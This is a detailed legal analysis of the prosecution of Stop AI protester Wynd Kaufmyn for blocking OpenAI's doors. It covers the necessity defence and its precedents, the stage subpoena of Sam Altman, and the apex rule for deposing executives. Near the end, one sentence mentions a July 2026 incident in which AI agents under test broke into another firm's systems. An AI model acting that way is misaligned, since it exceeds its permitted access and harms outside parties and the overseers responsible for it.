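6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Kaufmyn has to show that each of the six elements of the necessity defence is more likely true than not. The prosecution must still prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

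According to Sightline (2019), an environmental research group, the judge decides both whether the defendant may present evidence of necessity during the trial and whether that evidence is good enough to put the defence to the jury. In California the judge must instruct the jury on necessity if the defendant asks and there is "substantial evidence" for it, meaning enough that a reasonable jury, if it believed the evidence, could find the defence proved. The judge does not give the instruction if there is no evidence for one of the six elements, even if the evidence for the other five is excellent.

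Kaufmyn could easily meet some of these elements. She had taught at a city college for more than 40 years and had no part in building superintelligence, so nobody could say that she created the emergency. The chained door could have trapped people in a fire, but the office was closed, the people who had locked the door were sitting beside it, and the risk was trivial compared with human extinction.

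On a natural reading, the necessity defence did not require Kaufmyn to prove that AI would probably kill everyone. Someone who smells gas and breaks a neighbour's window has to show that there was a real threat and that breaking the window was a reasonable response to it, but not that the house was more likely than not to explode. A 20% chance of extinction would easily be serious enough.

Her sincerity is hard to doubt, given that she was willing to go to jail. But the instruction concerns belief that the act was necessary, and a person can believe in the danger without believing that a padlock will avert it. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason that Sam Altman received a subpoena, but neither suggests that they had held the technology back. The activists' statements on the day fit the defence better. Kirchner said through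 his bullhorn that they would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI.

The requirement of reasonable belief has the same two parts, the danger and the necessity of the act. An expert on AI can help a jury see why a sensible person would fear extinction, but expertise in AI does not show that such a person would think it necessary to lock that door.

### Emergencies and planned protests

California's judges interpret "emergency" strictly. The leading recent decision is *People v. Hsiung* (2026), which the California Court of Appeal for the district that includes San Francisco issued less than six weeks before prosecutors announced Kaufmyn's conviction. Wayne Hsiung, co-founder of the animal rights network Direct Action Everywhere, organised a 2018 protest in which several hundred activists entered an egg farm in Sonoma County and removed hens that they thought were suffering. In 2019 he advised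 and supported a similar action at a duck farm. His trial judge refused to let the jury consider necessity, and three appeal judges upheld that refusal.

The judges in Hsiung's case held that the defence requires an emergency that threatens imminent harm, and they used a dictionary to define an emergency as something unforeseen. Hsiung's side had obtained legal opinions, hired a veterinarian to review video footage, trained volunteers and timed the protests around an animal rights conference. The judges thought that people who prepare so thoroughly are not responding to an emergency. Stop AI had been blockading OpenAI for months by February 2025, and its members arrived with a chain, a padlock and a bullhorn. By the same reasoning, their protest was not a response to an emergency either.

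One objection to that reasoning is that people can have time to plan and still face imminent danger. Engineers who have watched a dam crack for a month still face an emergency in the week before it bursts. Christopher Berry, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting Hsiung, made a related point to Roemer (2026) in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, arguing that an emergency exists when the cruelty continues, every lawful avenue has failed and law enforcement won't act. Campaigners against superintelligence can add that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before the disaster, and that nobody will be able to recognise that chance. Reichstadter compared humanity to someone being pushed towards a cliff without knowing how close the edge is.

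The court's rule still makes some sense, because a person who had months to prepare a crime usually had months to try something legal. The engineers at the dam, for example, would telephone the authorities. Much of the argument over whether there was an emergency therefore concerns whether the defendant had legal alternatives.

California law gives a defendant some room to argue that she had no adequate alternative. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), an appeal court allowed a prisoner who had escaped to avoid a sexual attack to plead necessity, on strict conditions. One condition was that she had no time to complain to the authorities, or that a history of futile complaints had made doing so pointless. Kaufmyn could have argued that campaigners had complained to companies and politicians since 2023 without result. Hsiung, who had reported the farms to the county's prosecutors and sheriff, had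 made a similar argument. The judges answered that he could have sworn a complaint before a magistrate, who would have had to issue a search warrant.

No magistrate would have issued a warrant against OpenAI, because no law forbids trying to build superintelligence. This helps Kaufmyn because she had no legal remedy to neglect, but it also hurts her because California's judges look to the legislature to decide which evils can support the defence. They have refused it to a woman who hoarded cats to save them from being put down, because state law allows shelters to put cats down, and to people protesting at abortion clinics, because the patients were exercising a constitutional right. Kaufmyn's lawyer could have replied that the legislature has permitted companies to do AI research but has never approved their endangering everyone alive. That is a reasonable argument, but accepting it would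 have required a trial judge to go further than any of these precedents.

The most awkward alternative for the necessity defence was the sidewalk a few feet away, which the police had offered to the protesters. They could have said everything there that they said in front of the doors. To argue that the chain was necessary, the defence has to show that it did something a lawful protest on the sidewalk could not have done.

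### Indirect civil disobedience in *United States v. Schoon*

The main federal ruling on necessity and protest is *United States v. Schoon* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In December 1989 thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and ignored orders to leave. Three of them argued necessity, saying they had acted to prevent further bloodshed in El Salvador. The trial judge accepted that their motives were humanitarian but refused the defence, and the appeals court upheld that decision.

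The court distinguished direct from indirect civil disobedience. In direct civil disobedience, protesters break the law they object to, as civil rights activists did when they sat at segregated lunch counters, or physically stop a particular harm that a law is about to cause. As a hypothetical example of stopping such a harm, the judges described blocking the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city had ordered put into its drinking water. In indirect civil disobedience, protesters break some other law to draw attention to their cause. The court held that the necessity defence is never available for indirect civil disobedience against the policies of Congress.

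The court gave three reasons. First, the existence of a lawful policy is not a harm that courts recognise, so there was nothing to weigh against the crime. Second, the protest could not itself avert the bloodshed, because Congress would still have to change its mind, whereas a person who knocks down a house to make a firebreak directly stops the fire. Third, because Congress can always act, lobbying it is always a legal alternative, even if it is unlikely to succeed. The court deliberately did not rely on imminence, because it thought an indirect protest could well involve an imminent harm. It also said it suspected that protesters wanted to use the courtroom to publicise their grievances. Judge Fernandez agreed that the three defendants should lose but thought earlier decisions prevented the court from ruling out the defence in every such case.

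*Schoon* is a federal ruling that doesn't bind a state judge in San Francisco, and it differs from Kaufmyn's case in ways that help her. She was objecting to a company's work, not a government policy. Human extinction is a harm on any definition, so the court's argument about harm does little to weaken her case. She could also have compared blocking OpenAI's front door to stopping the delivery of the carcinogen, since the protesters were blocking the company they regarded as the source of the danger. The comparison is fair in principle, and the Tucson protesters had no comparison as strong.

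The court's points about causation and alternatives apply to Kaufmyn almost unchanged. Stop AI wants governments to ban superintelligence, so its protests work only if governments respond. California's jury instruction on necessity does not list causation as a separate element, but an act that does nothing to prevent a harm can hardly be necessary to prevent it.

An appeal court in Washington State was less strict in April 2019, when it reversed the conviction of Kenneth Ward, who had broken into a pipeline company's site near Anacortes in 2016 to shut off the flow of tar sands oil from Canada. Sightline reported that the court found he had a constitutional right to present a necessity defence to a jury, but it did not find that the defence was sound. Ward had also set out to close the pipeline himself, which gave him a far more direct claim to have prevented harm than a person sitting outside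 a closed office.

### The Boston pipeline ruling

Stop AI has cited a 2018 Boston case as a success for the necessity defence. Police made 198 arrests between October 2015 and September 2016 during a campaign to block construction of the West Roxbury Lateral gas pipeline. Thirteen of those arrested spent a year and a half preparing to argue necessity to a jury. They planned to call the climate scientist James Hansen and the campaigner Bill McKibben as witnesses, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Massachusetts v. West Roxbury Protesters*.

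The jury trial never took place. Shortly before it was due, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, which the Climate Disobedience Center (2018), a group supporting the defendants, compared to a parking ticket. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let each of the thirteen defendants briefly explain why they had acted, then found them not responsible by reason of necessity.

Activists can reasonably be encouraged that a judge accepted the argument, but the ruling has little legal weight. A single lower-court judge in another state made it, without a jury or the planned experts, in a case that no longer involved a crime. The Climate Disobedience Center, which was on the winning side, complained that by reducing the charges the prosecutor had avoided "what could have been a groundbreaking legal case", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Judge Drops Charges Against 13* (2018). A group that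 hopes to use necessity to go on blocking doors needs an appeal court to approve the defence in a criminal case, and the Boston defendants never had the chance to seek that approval.

### What a locked door does to a 20% risk

If the activists are right about the danger, the chance of extinction might be 20%, the figure from Hinton that Stop AI's members often cite. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would then be 20% of eight billion, or 1.6 billion. Almost any misdemeanour looks minor next to that, so the defence could not fail on the ground that the harm is too small.

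If the chain delayed the arrival of superintelligence by one hour, and extinction therefore came an hour later, everyone alive would get an extra hour. Eight billion hours is roughly 900,000 years, and 20% of that is about 180,000 years of life. Such a delay would probably have been worth a trespass conviction many times over, even though any benefits of AI would also arrive an hour late.

There is no reason to think the blockade delayed AI development. The office was closed and nobody was due at work, OpenAI's rivals carried on as usual, and the police soon came and cut the chain. If the blockade caused no delay, it had no benefit, even if the risk of extinction was 90%.

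A defender of the blockade could argue instead that it worked through publicity. If a ban that removed the whole risk would save 1.6 billion expected lives, and news of the arrests raised the chance of an effective worldwide ban by one in a million, that news would save 1,600 expected lives. This is the activists' best argument, and it deserves to be taken seriously as a moral argument, but it has two legal problems. First, the benefit depends on voters and legislators choosing to act, as the Tucson protest depended on Congress. Second, the chain can be credited only with the publicity it added beyond what a rally on the sidewalk would have brought. That extra publicity may have been small, and its effect could have been negative if the arrests put people off.

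By the same arithmetic, when 1.6 billion lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of helping would excuse burglary or arson as readily as chaining a door. Judges can't run a criminal justice system on that basis, so they require a close connection between the act and the harm and the lack of a lawful alternative.

A more effective protest would make causation easier to prove, but it would also let the prosecutor argue that the defendant created more danger. If protesters had cut the power to a data centre during a training run, they could claim to have stopped real work, as Ward could claim to have stopped oil. But the owners would presumably have restarted the run within days, the activists could still have lobbied a legislature, and the power cut would have done much more damage than the actual protest.

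### The trial and the verdict

The three defendants' trial was due to begin on 5 December 2025. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. He had broken with Stop AI by then and has since disappeared. On 4 December police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters. The court moved the trial to 29 January 2026, but it did not start then. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn was the only defendant when the trial began and that she had received only a few days' notice.

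Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. The defence could not call Altman, because a judge had quashed his subpoena in December. Its expert witness was Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers to warn about uncontrolled AI. Having Russell testify was a notable success for the defence, since the judge in Elon Musk's separate suit against OpenAI had barred him from discussing extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

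The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on 9 June 2026 and said it rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her claim was overstated, because the charges concerned trespass, obstruction and refusing to leave, and the evidence her office described showed little danger to anyone. Kaufmyn said that, after Russell's testimony, the verdict surprised her and made her "disappointed in humans".

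It is unclear whether the judge instructed the jury on necessity. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that jurors rejected Kaufmyn's argument that her actions were necessary. NDTV (2026) quoted David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, as saying more explicitly that they had "rejected" the necessity defence. Jurors can only reject a defence if the judge lets them consider it, so both accounts suggest that the jury received the instruction. But Krueger is a supporter, not a lawyer, and people often say that a jury rejected an argument when they only mean that it convicted. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention necessity.

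Russell's appearance doesn't establish that the judge instructed the jury on necessity. In the 2016 trial of the Delta 5, who had blocked oil trains, a Washington State judge let the jury hear expert witnesses on necessity. He then refused to give an instruction on the defence, and the jurors had to disregard everything the defence experts had said, according to The Stranger's *Delta 5 Trial Update* (2016). Kaufmyn's judge may have done something similar, and the recent higher-court decision against Hsiung gave the judge a strong reason to refuse the instruction.

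The appeal court's decision in Hsiung's case gave the judge another reason to admit Russell's evidence. The court rejected necessity as an excuse, but it reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions, including one for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Kaufmyn faced a charge under the same subsection, which requires jurors to find that the defendant specifically intended to interfere with a *lawful* business. The court held that a defendant who honestly but mistakenly believed that necessity made the act legal might not have that intent, so Hsiung was entitled to tell the jury what he had believed and why.

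The state's attorney general objects that this turns a defendant's own moral code into a defence. In a filing that Roemer quotes, a deputy wrote, "In short, a belief in necessity is now a defense." That exaggerates the ruling, which covers only crimes that require a specific intent. The court also left in place Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave the property. Still, the ruling offered Kaufmyn a more promising argument than necessity. She would have had to show that she honestly believed the law was on her side. Reichstadter's words at the door suggest that he believed this. Kaufmyn's statements that she was prepared for jail make it harder to believe that she did, and in any case the jury convicted her on that count.

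The count of interfering with a business is also in dispute. Prosecutors listed it among the convictions, but Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed it "because of first amendment issues". Both accounts are probably accurate, because a judge can dismiss a count after the jury has convicted on it, and the prosecutors made their announcement before the sentencing, which they expected on 22 June. The August news reports that still list four convictions appear to repeat that announcement, so they are not independent evidence that the count still stands. Without a published court order, Mishaan's statement is the only direct evidence of the dismissal, though a defence lawyer would have little to gain by inventing a ruling that prosecutors could easily disprove.

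### The sentence and the stay-away orders

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. She received a 14-day sentence, about half what she had predicted, and expected to serve seven days because each day served counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She reported to jail on 14 August 2026.

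Democracy Now! reported that Kaufmyn was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. She may well be the first to serve a sentence for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in a San Francisco jail the previous December. Krueger predicted that history might remember her as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Kaufmyn played down the comparison, noting that her sentence was short. She had been jailed briefly several times before, over causes that included nuclear disarmament and Palestine. The legal difference from Parks is larger than the difference in punishment, because what Parks did would have counted as direct civil disobedience under *Schoon*.

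Kaufmyn's 20-yard limit is a stay-away order, a court order that bars a defendant from a particular place. A judge can impose one before trial, as happened to Reichstadter, or as part of a sentence. Returning to a public sidewalk is ordinarily not a crime, but a protester under a stay-away order can be jailed for it.

The order is therefore a powerful response to Stop AI's original plan of returning to the doors after every release. Reichstadter announced online on 3 December that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. Police arrested him there the next day for allegedly violating the order, and the jail was still holding him without bond that Friday. Detention without bail before trial is severe for a man charged with blocking doors, but he had been told exactly what not to do and had said publicly that he would do it.

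He was free again by February 2026, when he went walking with a reporter for UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), and he spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. It is unclear what happened to his own charges. The reporters who covered her trial did not explain why he wasn't tried with her, or whether prosecutors had dropped his case, agreed a plea or postponed it.

Kaufmyn's order is mild by comparison, since 20 yards is about the width of a city street. But it probably bars her from the stretch of sidewalk that the police offered her in 2025 as a lawful alternative, which she turned down. Mishaan said the defence would challenge the order at the next court date. Even before the sentence, Kaufmyn and other organisers had begun to demonstrate at City Hall instead of at company offices because, she said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". The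 strategy is sensible, but it comes close to accepting the court's reasoning in *Schoon* that people who want to change the law have to persuade lawmakers.

No appeal against Kaufmyn's conviction itself has been reported. If she appeals, much will depend on what Begert told the jury and on Hsiung's case, which may not be over. By mid-July 2026, Hsiung and the attorney general had both asked the California Supreme Court to review that case. Hsiung thinks the lower court defined necessity too narrowly, while the attorney general objects to its ruling on mistaken belief.

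## The subpoena served on Sam Altman

Before Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, the defence tried to call Sam Altman as a witness. He had warned publicly that AI could end in disaster, and the defendants wanted a jury to hear him say so under oath. Delivering the subpoena on a theatre stage made national news, but the legal procedure was ordinary.

### How a defendant summons a witness

In California, a criminal defendant doesn't need a judge's permission to summon most witnesses. Under section 1326 of the Penal Code, a public defender, a public defender's investigator or a defendant's private lawyer may sign and issue a subpoena, as may prosecutors and their investigators. Defendants can also ask the court clerk for blank subpoenas, which the clerk must supply free and in whatever number they require. The standard wording in section 1327 is addressed to the witness from "the people of the State of California"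 and begins "You are commanded to appear", so a defence subpoena carries the authority of the same state that is prosecuting the defendant.

The main exception is for witnesses more than 150 miles away. In *Lucas v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Court of Appeal explained that a defendant who wants to summon such a witness must first swear that the testimony is material and get a judge's endorsement. People in civil cases can summon a witness from anywhere in the state without doing this, though the witness can demand travel money and a day's fee in advance. The exception did not affect Altman, who has a home in the Bay Area. The defence could summon him without explaining why it needed him, and would have to explain only if he objected.

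### What counts as service

A subpoena is binding only once it has been served, or formally delivered. Section 1328 of the Penal Code, as published by FindLaw, allows anyone except the defendant to serve it by delivering a copy "to the witness personally". The server must also be over 18 and fill in a form recording the delivery, according to an instruction sheet from Orange County Superior Court. As a defendant, Sam Kirchner could not have served Altman, but nearly any other member of Stop AI could have.

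Service by email or post is much weaker than delivery in person. Under section 1328d of the California Penal Code, a subpoena sent by mail, messenger, email or fax takes effect only when the witness acknowledges it and proves their identity with a date of birth and a driving licence or state identity card number. A witness who never replies has no duty to appear. In some kinds of case, according to the California Courts guide *Serving court papers*, a server who has failed several times may leave the papers with another adult at the person's home or workplace and post a second copy. Section 1328 has no equivalent for an ordinary adult witness in a criminal trial. The rules therefore favour a witness with a reception desk and a security team, because the defence has to get someone close enough to hand over the subpoena.

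Someone who is close enough to the process server cannot avoid service by refusing the papers. The California Court of Appeal ruled on this in *In re Ball* in 1934. A process server approached a businessman named Ball, whom he had served before at the same spot, and told him from about twelve feet away that he had "another one of those things". Ball replied that the man had nothing for him and began to walk off. The server tossed the papers towards him, and they landed a few feet away. Ball left them there and later argued that nobody had served him. The court held that if two people are within easy speaking distance, and a reasonable person would realise that one is trying to serve the other, walking away does not defeat service. The state courts' guide likewise tells servers that they can leave the papers on the ground in front of someone who won't take them.

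The penalty for contempt is a fine of up to $1,000, up to five days in jail, or both, according to FindLaw. Under section 1331 of the California Penal Code, a witness who ignores a defence subpoena without good cause also owes the defendant $100, though the defendant has to sue to get it. Those sums would not matter to a billionaire, but the prospect of jail or arrest might. Section 1328d bars arrest warrants for witnesses who only acknowledged a subpoena sent by email or post, which implies that a judge can order the arrest of a witness who received it in person.

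### The right to witnesses and its limit

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a defendant the right to "compulsory process", meaning that the court must use its power to bring in witnesses in his favour, though he is not entitled to every witness he names.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit in *United States v. Valenzuela-Bernal* (1982). Prosecutors had charged a driver with transporting a man who was in the country illegally, and the government deported two other passengers before the driver's lawyer could talk to them. The driver argued that this had deprived him of witnesses. The Court noted that he had been with the passengers throughout and had never tried to explain how they could help him. It held that a defendant must make "some plausible showing" of how the missing testimony would have been "both material and favorable". Testimony is material, roughly, if it could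 affect the verdict.

Justice Brennan's dissent makes a fair point. The surest way to learn what a witness would say is to interview him, so a rule that requires defendants to show the value of testimony they have had no chance to hear can be self-defeating. The majority answered that losing the chance to interview a witness might justify requiring less detail from the defendant, but could not excuse him from offering anything at all.

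California's courts follow the same principle. *People v. Fernandez* (1990), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, describes the protected witness as one who can testify to "events that he had personally observed" and whose evidence would be relevant and material to the defence. The missing witness in a stabbing case that reached the California Supreme Court in 2010 easily met this standard. He was the only person besides the victim who had seen the attack, and the trial judge found his evidence material. It was much harder to argue that Altman met it, since nothing suggests that he saw anyone lock the office doors on a Saturday, when the office was closed.

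A witness can respond to a subpoena with a motion to quash, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in a dispute over documents. According to the Los Angeles law firm Greg Hill & Associates, the defence can issue a subpoena for documents without stating good cause, but must show good cause if someone moves to quash it, and simply wanting all the information is not enough. A judge presumably applies a similar standard to a subpoena for testimony.

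Prosecutors can also ask a court to quash a defence subpoena. In *People v. Singletary* (1969), a prosecutor argued that a subpoenaed police lieutenant had no relevant evidence and was being called only to make him name an informant. Altman's lawyers could have argued similarly that he knew nothing about the blockade and was subpoenaed only to get him into a courtroom in front of reporters. It is unknown whether they did, because their motion has not been reported in any detail and Gabriel Bronshteyn, the lawyer who spoke for him, declined to comment to KQED.

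### The theatre on 3 November 2025

The San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, was acting for the defence in the Stop AI case. Its spokesperson, Valerie Ibarra, said that investigators had made "several prior attempts" to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Under the rules on service, neither route was likely to work unless he cooperated. Handing the subpoena to a receptionist would not have counted as serving Altman, and uploading it to the company's website would have counted only if he had acknowledged it and identified himself.

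On the evening of Monday 3 November, Altman was due to talk with Steve Kerr, the Golden State Warriors basketball coach, at the Sydney Goldstein Theater. *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025), by two reporters for the news site SFGATE who were in the audience, gives the fullest account. Moments after the speakers sat down, a man left his second-row seat and jumped onto the stage, holding out a piece of paper. He mentioned the public defender's office and said he had a subpoena for Altman. Altman stayed in his chair. The moderator, Manny Yekutiel, stepped in front of the man, took the paper and passed it over Altman's shoulder to a security official, who walked off with it. Guards led the man away while the nearly full house booed.

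Altman never touched the document, but the service was probably valid. The server was within a few feet of him and had announced what the paper was and whom it was for, which is clearer than anything the server said to Ball. Altman's lawyers could have pointed out that Ball refused the papers himself, whereas a third person intercepted Altman's. That distinction seems thin, because if it held, anyone with a bodyguard could avoid testifying.

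Some of the coverage overstated what had happened. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* said that he was now required to appear, but a witness can move to quash a subpoena, and Altman did. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* reported that the investigator had issued the subpoena on behalf of Stop AI, but the group was not on trial and had no power to summon anyone. That right belonged to the defendants, regardless of why they had blocked the door.

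### Stunt or ordinary service

Yekutiel told the SFGATE reporters that he suspected a stunt, though he hadn't read the document. His suspicion was reasonable. The man had a seat in the front corner of the theatre with direct access to the stage. Stop AI claimed credit online overnight. The defendants openly wanted publicity from the case, and the start of a celebrity interview was an especially good time to get it.

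The public defender's office gave a plainer explanation, that Altman was a potential witness and earlier attempts to reach him had failed. Several facts support this. The man was an investigator for the office. The law would have let the group send one of its own supporters instead, the obvious choice if the subpoena were only for show. Altman's presence at the event was advertised in advance, so the investigator could be sure of finding him. The state courts' guide encourages people to "Be creative!" and suggests catching someone at a gym or coffee shop, and serving him on stage was an extreme version of that advice.

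The office's account is weakest on its earlier attempts to serve Altman, because it did not say when or how often it had tried. A month of trying would justify serving him on stage much more than two half-hearted visits to a reception desk would. An investigator could also have waited at the stage door, although he might not have got past security.

Both accounts are probably right, because they concern different people. The investigator needed to serve a well-guarded man, and Stop AI wanted an audience. Nothing published shows that the office chose the theatre to please the group. Legally it made little difference, since section 1328 does not require the server to be discreet. On a motion to quash, motive could matter mainly as a reason to doubt that Altman had anything useful to say. Regardless of the publicity, the defendants were entitled to his evidence if it was material, and he could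 have had the subpoena quashed if it was not.

### The ruling of 21 November and the December order

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista declined to rule and left the question to whichever judge presided over the trial. This was sensible because the trial judge would also decide whether the jury could consider the necessity defence, and Altman's relevance depended on that decision.

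The motion was apparently still undecided when KQED reported the ruling on 5 December. Gazetteer SF later reported, in an article on the opening of Kaufmyn's trial, that the subpoena "was quashed in December". No published report names the judge or gives the reasons. It is also unclear how the order fits with Evangelista's ruling. The court may have assigned a trial judge early, or another judge may have taken the motion after all. Michael Begert eventually presided, but nobody has reported whether he made the order.

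Kaufmyn's comments suggest that the subpoena failed at least partly because no judge had yet allowed the necessity defence. She said that her side hoped to reissue the subpoena, and that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if "we get the necessity defense". It would be strange to hope for a second attempt if the first judge had found that Altman could never have anything relevant to say. But she is not a lawyer, and her remark is compatible with other grounds, such as a judge's view that her side could prove the same facts without him.

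### What Altman could have told the jury

Without the necessity defence, Altman had almost no relevant testimony to give. The defendants admitted blocking OpenAI's business, so the jury only had to decide what Kaufmyn did at the door, what the police told her and what she intended. A police officer or building manager could testify to the first two, and only Kaufmyn could speak to her intentions.

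Once the defence was allowed, the danger from AI became part of the case. Altman then looked more relevant, particularly to whether Kaufmyn's belief was reasonable. She cited his statement that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us" as one of her reasons for blocking the gates. Because he heads the company, his statement makes it easier to think that a sensible person might be frightened.

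But she did not need Altman in court to make that argument. It depends on what she knew on 22 February 2025, and she could tell the jury herself what she had read. The usual objection would be hearsay, the rule against using a statement made outside court to prove that what it asserts is true. That rule doesn't stop a defendant from repeating a warning to explain why she was afraid, even if the person who gave the warning never testifies.

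The same reasoning limits the value of anything secret Altman might have revealed. If he had admitted on the stand that in early 2025 his engineers privately thought a dangerous system was months away, that could not have made Kaufmyn's belief reasonable when she sat down at the door, because she had never heard it.

Altman's testimony could, however, have helped with another part of the defence, the requirement of an emergency, and this is the strongest reason for calling him. His published warnings were general and undated, while a jury deciding whether harm was imminent would want to know how fast OpenAI was moving, what its tests had found and how worried its staff were. An outside expert such as Russell would have no inside knowledge of these things. The hearsay rule would also be a serious obstacle to using public statements to prove that the danger was real, but it would not have kept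 out Altman's sworn answers.

The defence would still have had to show plausibly that Altman's answers would help. Brennan's complaint has some force here, since the driver in *Valenzuela-Bernal* had at least spent time with his witnesses, whereas Kaufmyn had no way to question Altman beforehand. She could point to his public warnings to suggest what he might say. But the jury would have had less need for his testimony the more closely it matched those warnings, and the defence could only guess at anything he might add.

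The defence might also have been wrong to expect Altman's testimony to help. He is a practised speaker whose company describes its aim as AI that "benefits all of humanity", and he would probably have told the jury that the risks were serious but that OpenAI was managing them. At the theatre, on the night of the subpoena, he said that AI "could go really wrong", and the audience laughed, according to Gazetteer SF's *A table divided*. A defence lawyer could have confronted him with his earlier words, but the jury might well have found him reassuring. He also could not have helped with the weakest part of the case, the claim that chaining the doors prevented anything.

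Stop AI's members wanted something different from his testimony. Guido Reichstadter expected Altman to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". That would have been a confession by OpenAI, which the jury had no power to convict. Losing Altman as a witness probably did little harm to Kaufmyn's defense, because Russell could explain the danger and she could explain her fear. It hurt publicity much more, since an expert witness attracts far less press attention than the chief executive of OpenAI.

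No report suggests that the defence ever reissued the subpoena. A second attempt would have meant serving Altman again and probably facing another motion to quash, and Kaufmyn had only a few days' notice of her trial. Altman did testify in Oakland in May 2026, but on a different matter. KQED's *Sam Altman defends himself from Elon Musk accusations in OpenAI trial* (2026) describes him answering Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its founding promise to work for the public good.

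## When AI executives must testify in civil cases

Sam Altman never testified in the protesters' case, but on 12 May 2026 he testified in a civil suit in Oakland, where a lawyer asked him whether he was trustworthy. Civil suits are the usual way to question executives under oath. For months before a trial, each side can demand the other's documents and take depositions, a stage called discovery. Judges limit how far up a company's hierarchy these depositions can go.

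### The apex rule

Under the apex rule, lawyers may not depose a top executive who has no unique personal knowledge of the case, at least until they have tried lower-ranking sources.

California's version of the rule grew out of an industrial accident. In 1980 William Frysinger, a sheet-metal worker, fell 65 feet down an empty lift shaft and needed round-the-clock care for the rest of his life. His employer's insurer, Liberty Mutual, was supposed to provide it, but his wife, Gunda, did so herself for eight years. By her account, the company then promised to take over, but never intended to and made the promise only so that she would keep caring for him. She sued the company, a local claims manager and the chief executive, Gary Countryman, for fraud, and wanted to depose Countryman.

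The plaintiff had little evidence that Countryman, Liberty Mutual's president, was involved. Her lawyer had sent copies of two angry letters to "President, Liberty Mutual Insurance Co." Countryman swore that he knew nothing about the matter, and his assistant swore that she passed letters of that kind to someone more junior. The trial judge allowed the deposition anyway, but three appeal judges overruled him.

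In *Liberty Mutual Ins. Co. v. Superior Court* (1992), Justice Haning set out what a trial judge should do when a top executive objects to being deposed. The judge first asks whether the plaintiff has shown good cause to think that the executive has "unique or superior personal knowledge" of something relevant. If not, the plaintiff must start with less intrusive methods, such as sending the executive written questions about what he knows, deposing the employees who dealt with the matter, and deposing the company through a representative it chooses. If these fail and the plaintiff can still make a plausible case that the executive has necessary information, the judge may allow the deposition.

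Haning's first reason was that the head of a large company will seldom know about one claim handled several levels below him. His second was that letting any plaintiff start with the top executive would create great potential for harassment, because lawyers in a vast number of injury claims could depose the president of any company whose product was somehow involved. In his example, someone suing a carmaker over a badly designed brake shoe should not start by deposing the chief executive.

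Gunda Frysinger's side objected that an executive's claim to know nothing is self-serving. Haning answered that the claim is at least believable from someone at the top, whereas a junior employee connected to the case could not avoid a deposition that way. That answer is reasonable, but the rule still benefits executives who arrange not to know things. Countryman's ignorance was partly the result of an office routine that kept complaints off his desk, and the routine helped him in court. A plaintiff can still start with the employees who read the letters and work up to the executive, but this costs more and takes longer.

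California similarly protects the heads of government agencies, which would matter in lawsuits against officials over AI policy. According to a summary of the California Court of Appeal's *Contractors' State License Board v. Superior Court*, lawyers can depose an agency head only if he has direct personal knowledge of important facts and the information isn't available elsewhere.

### The federal version

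Musk's suit and the large copyright cases against OpenAI are in federal courts, where judges apply a similar test with a different emphasis. The standard example is Apple's patent suit against Samsung, in which Apple wanted to depose six senior Samsung people, including the chief executive, Gee Sung Choi. In the 2012 *Order Granting-in-Part Plaintiff's Motion to Compel Depositions*, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether the executive had "unique first-hand, non-repetitive knowledge" and whether the other side had exhausted less intrusive methods. The judge added a sliding scale that gives witnesses more protection the nearer they are to the top and the weaker their connection to the evidence.

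Apple had documents suggesting that Choi led a change of design strategy while Samsung was developing some of the disputed products, and the judge let Apple depose him for up to two hours. The judge did not let Apple depose Jong Kyun Shin, who ran the mobile division. The evidence mostly showed him telling his staff to keep up with the iPhone, which any executive in the industry might have done. In an earlier case, the same court had let lawyers question Google's chief executive, partly because he was a named inventor on several of the patents.

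The burden of proof differs too. Haning expected the plaintiff to show good cause for questioning the executive. The magistrate judge in the Samsung case made Samsung justify the protection, and wrote that courts very rarely forbid a deposition completely. Some federal courts reject the doctrine. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *When Must Executives Testify in Corporate Litigation?* cites *Serrano v. Cintas* (2012), in which the Sixth Circuit reversed a lower court. It also describes a Wisconsin judge who reached a similar compromise without mentioning the doctrine, ordering an executive to answer questions on three topics for an hour each.

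If a campaign group sued OpenAI over the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents under test broke into another firm's systems, a judge would send the group's lawyers first to the engineers who ran the tests, because they would know what had happened. Altman's public warnings that AI could end in disaster would not change that, since anyone can read them. But if an engineer produced an email in which Altman had told the engineers to carry on despite a warning, Altman would look much more like Choi, and the lawyers could probably question him about that decision.

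Haning had in mind an insurer that handled a huge number of claims. That reasoning fits a frontier lab less well, because its chief executive may personally decide which model to release and what to promise about its safety. The more of those decisions the executive makes, the harder it is to argue that somebody else knows more about them.

### Defendants, company representatives and outside witnesses

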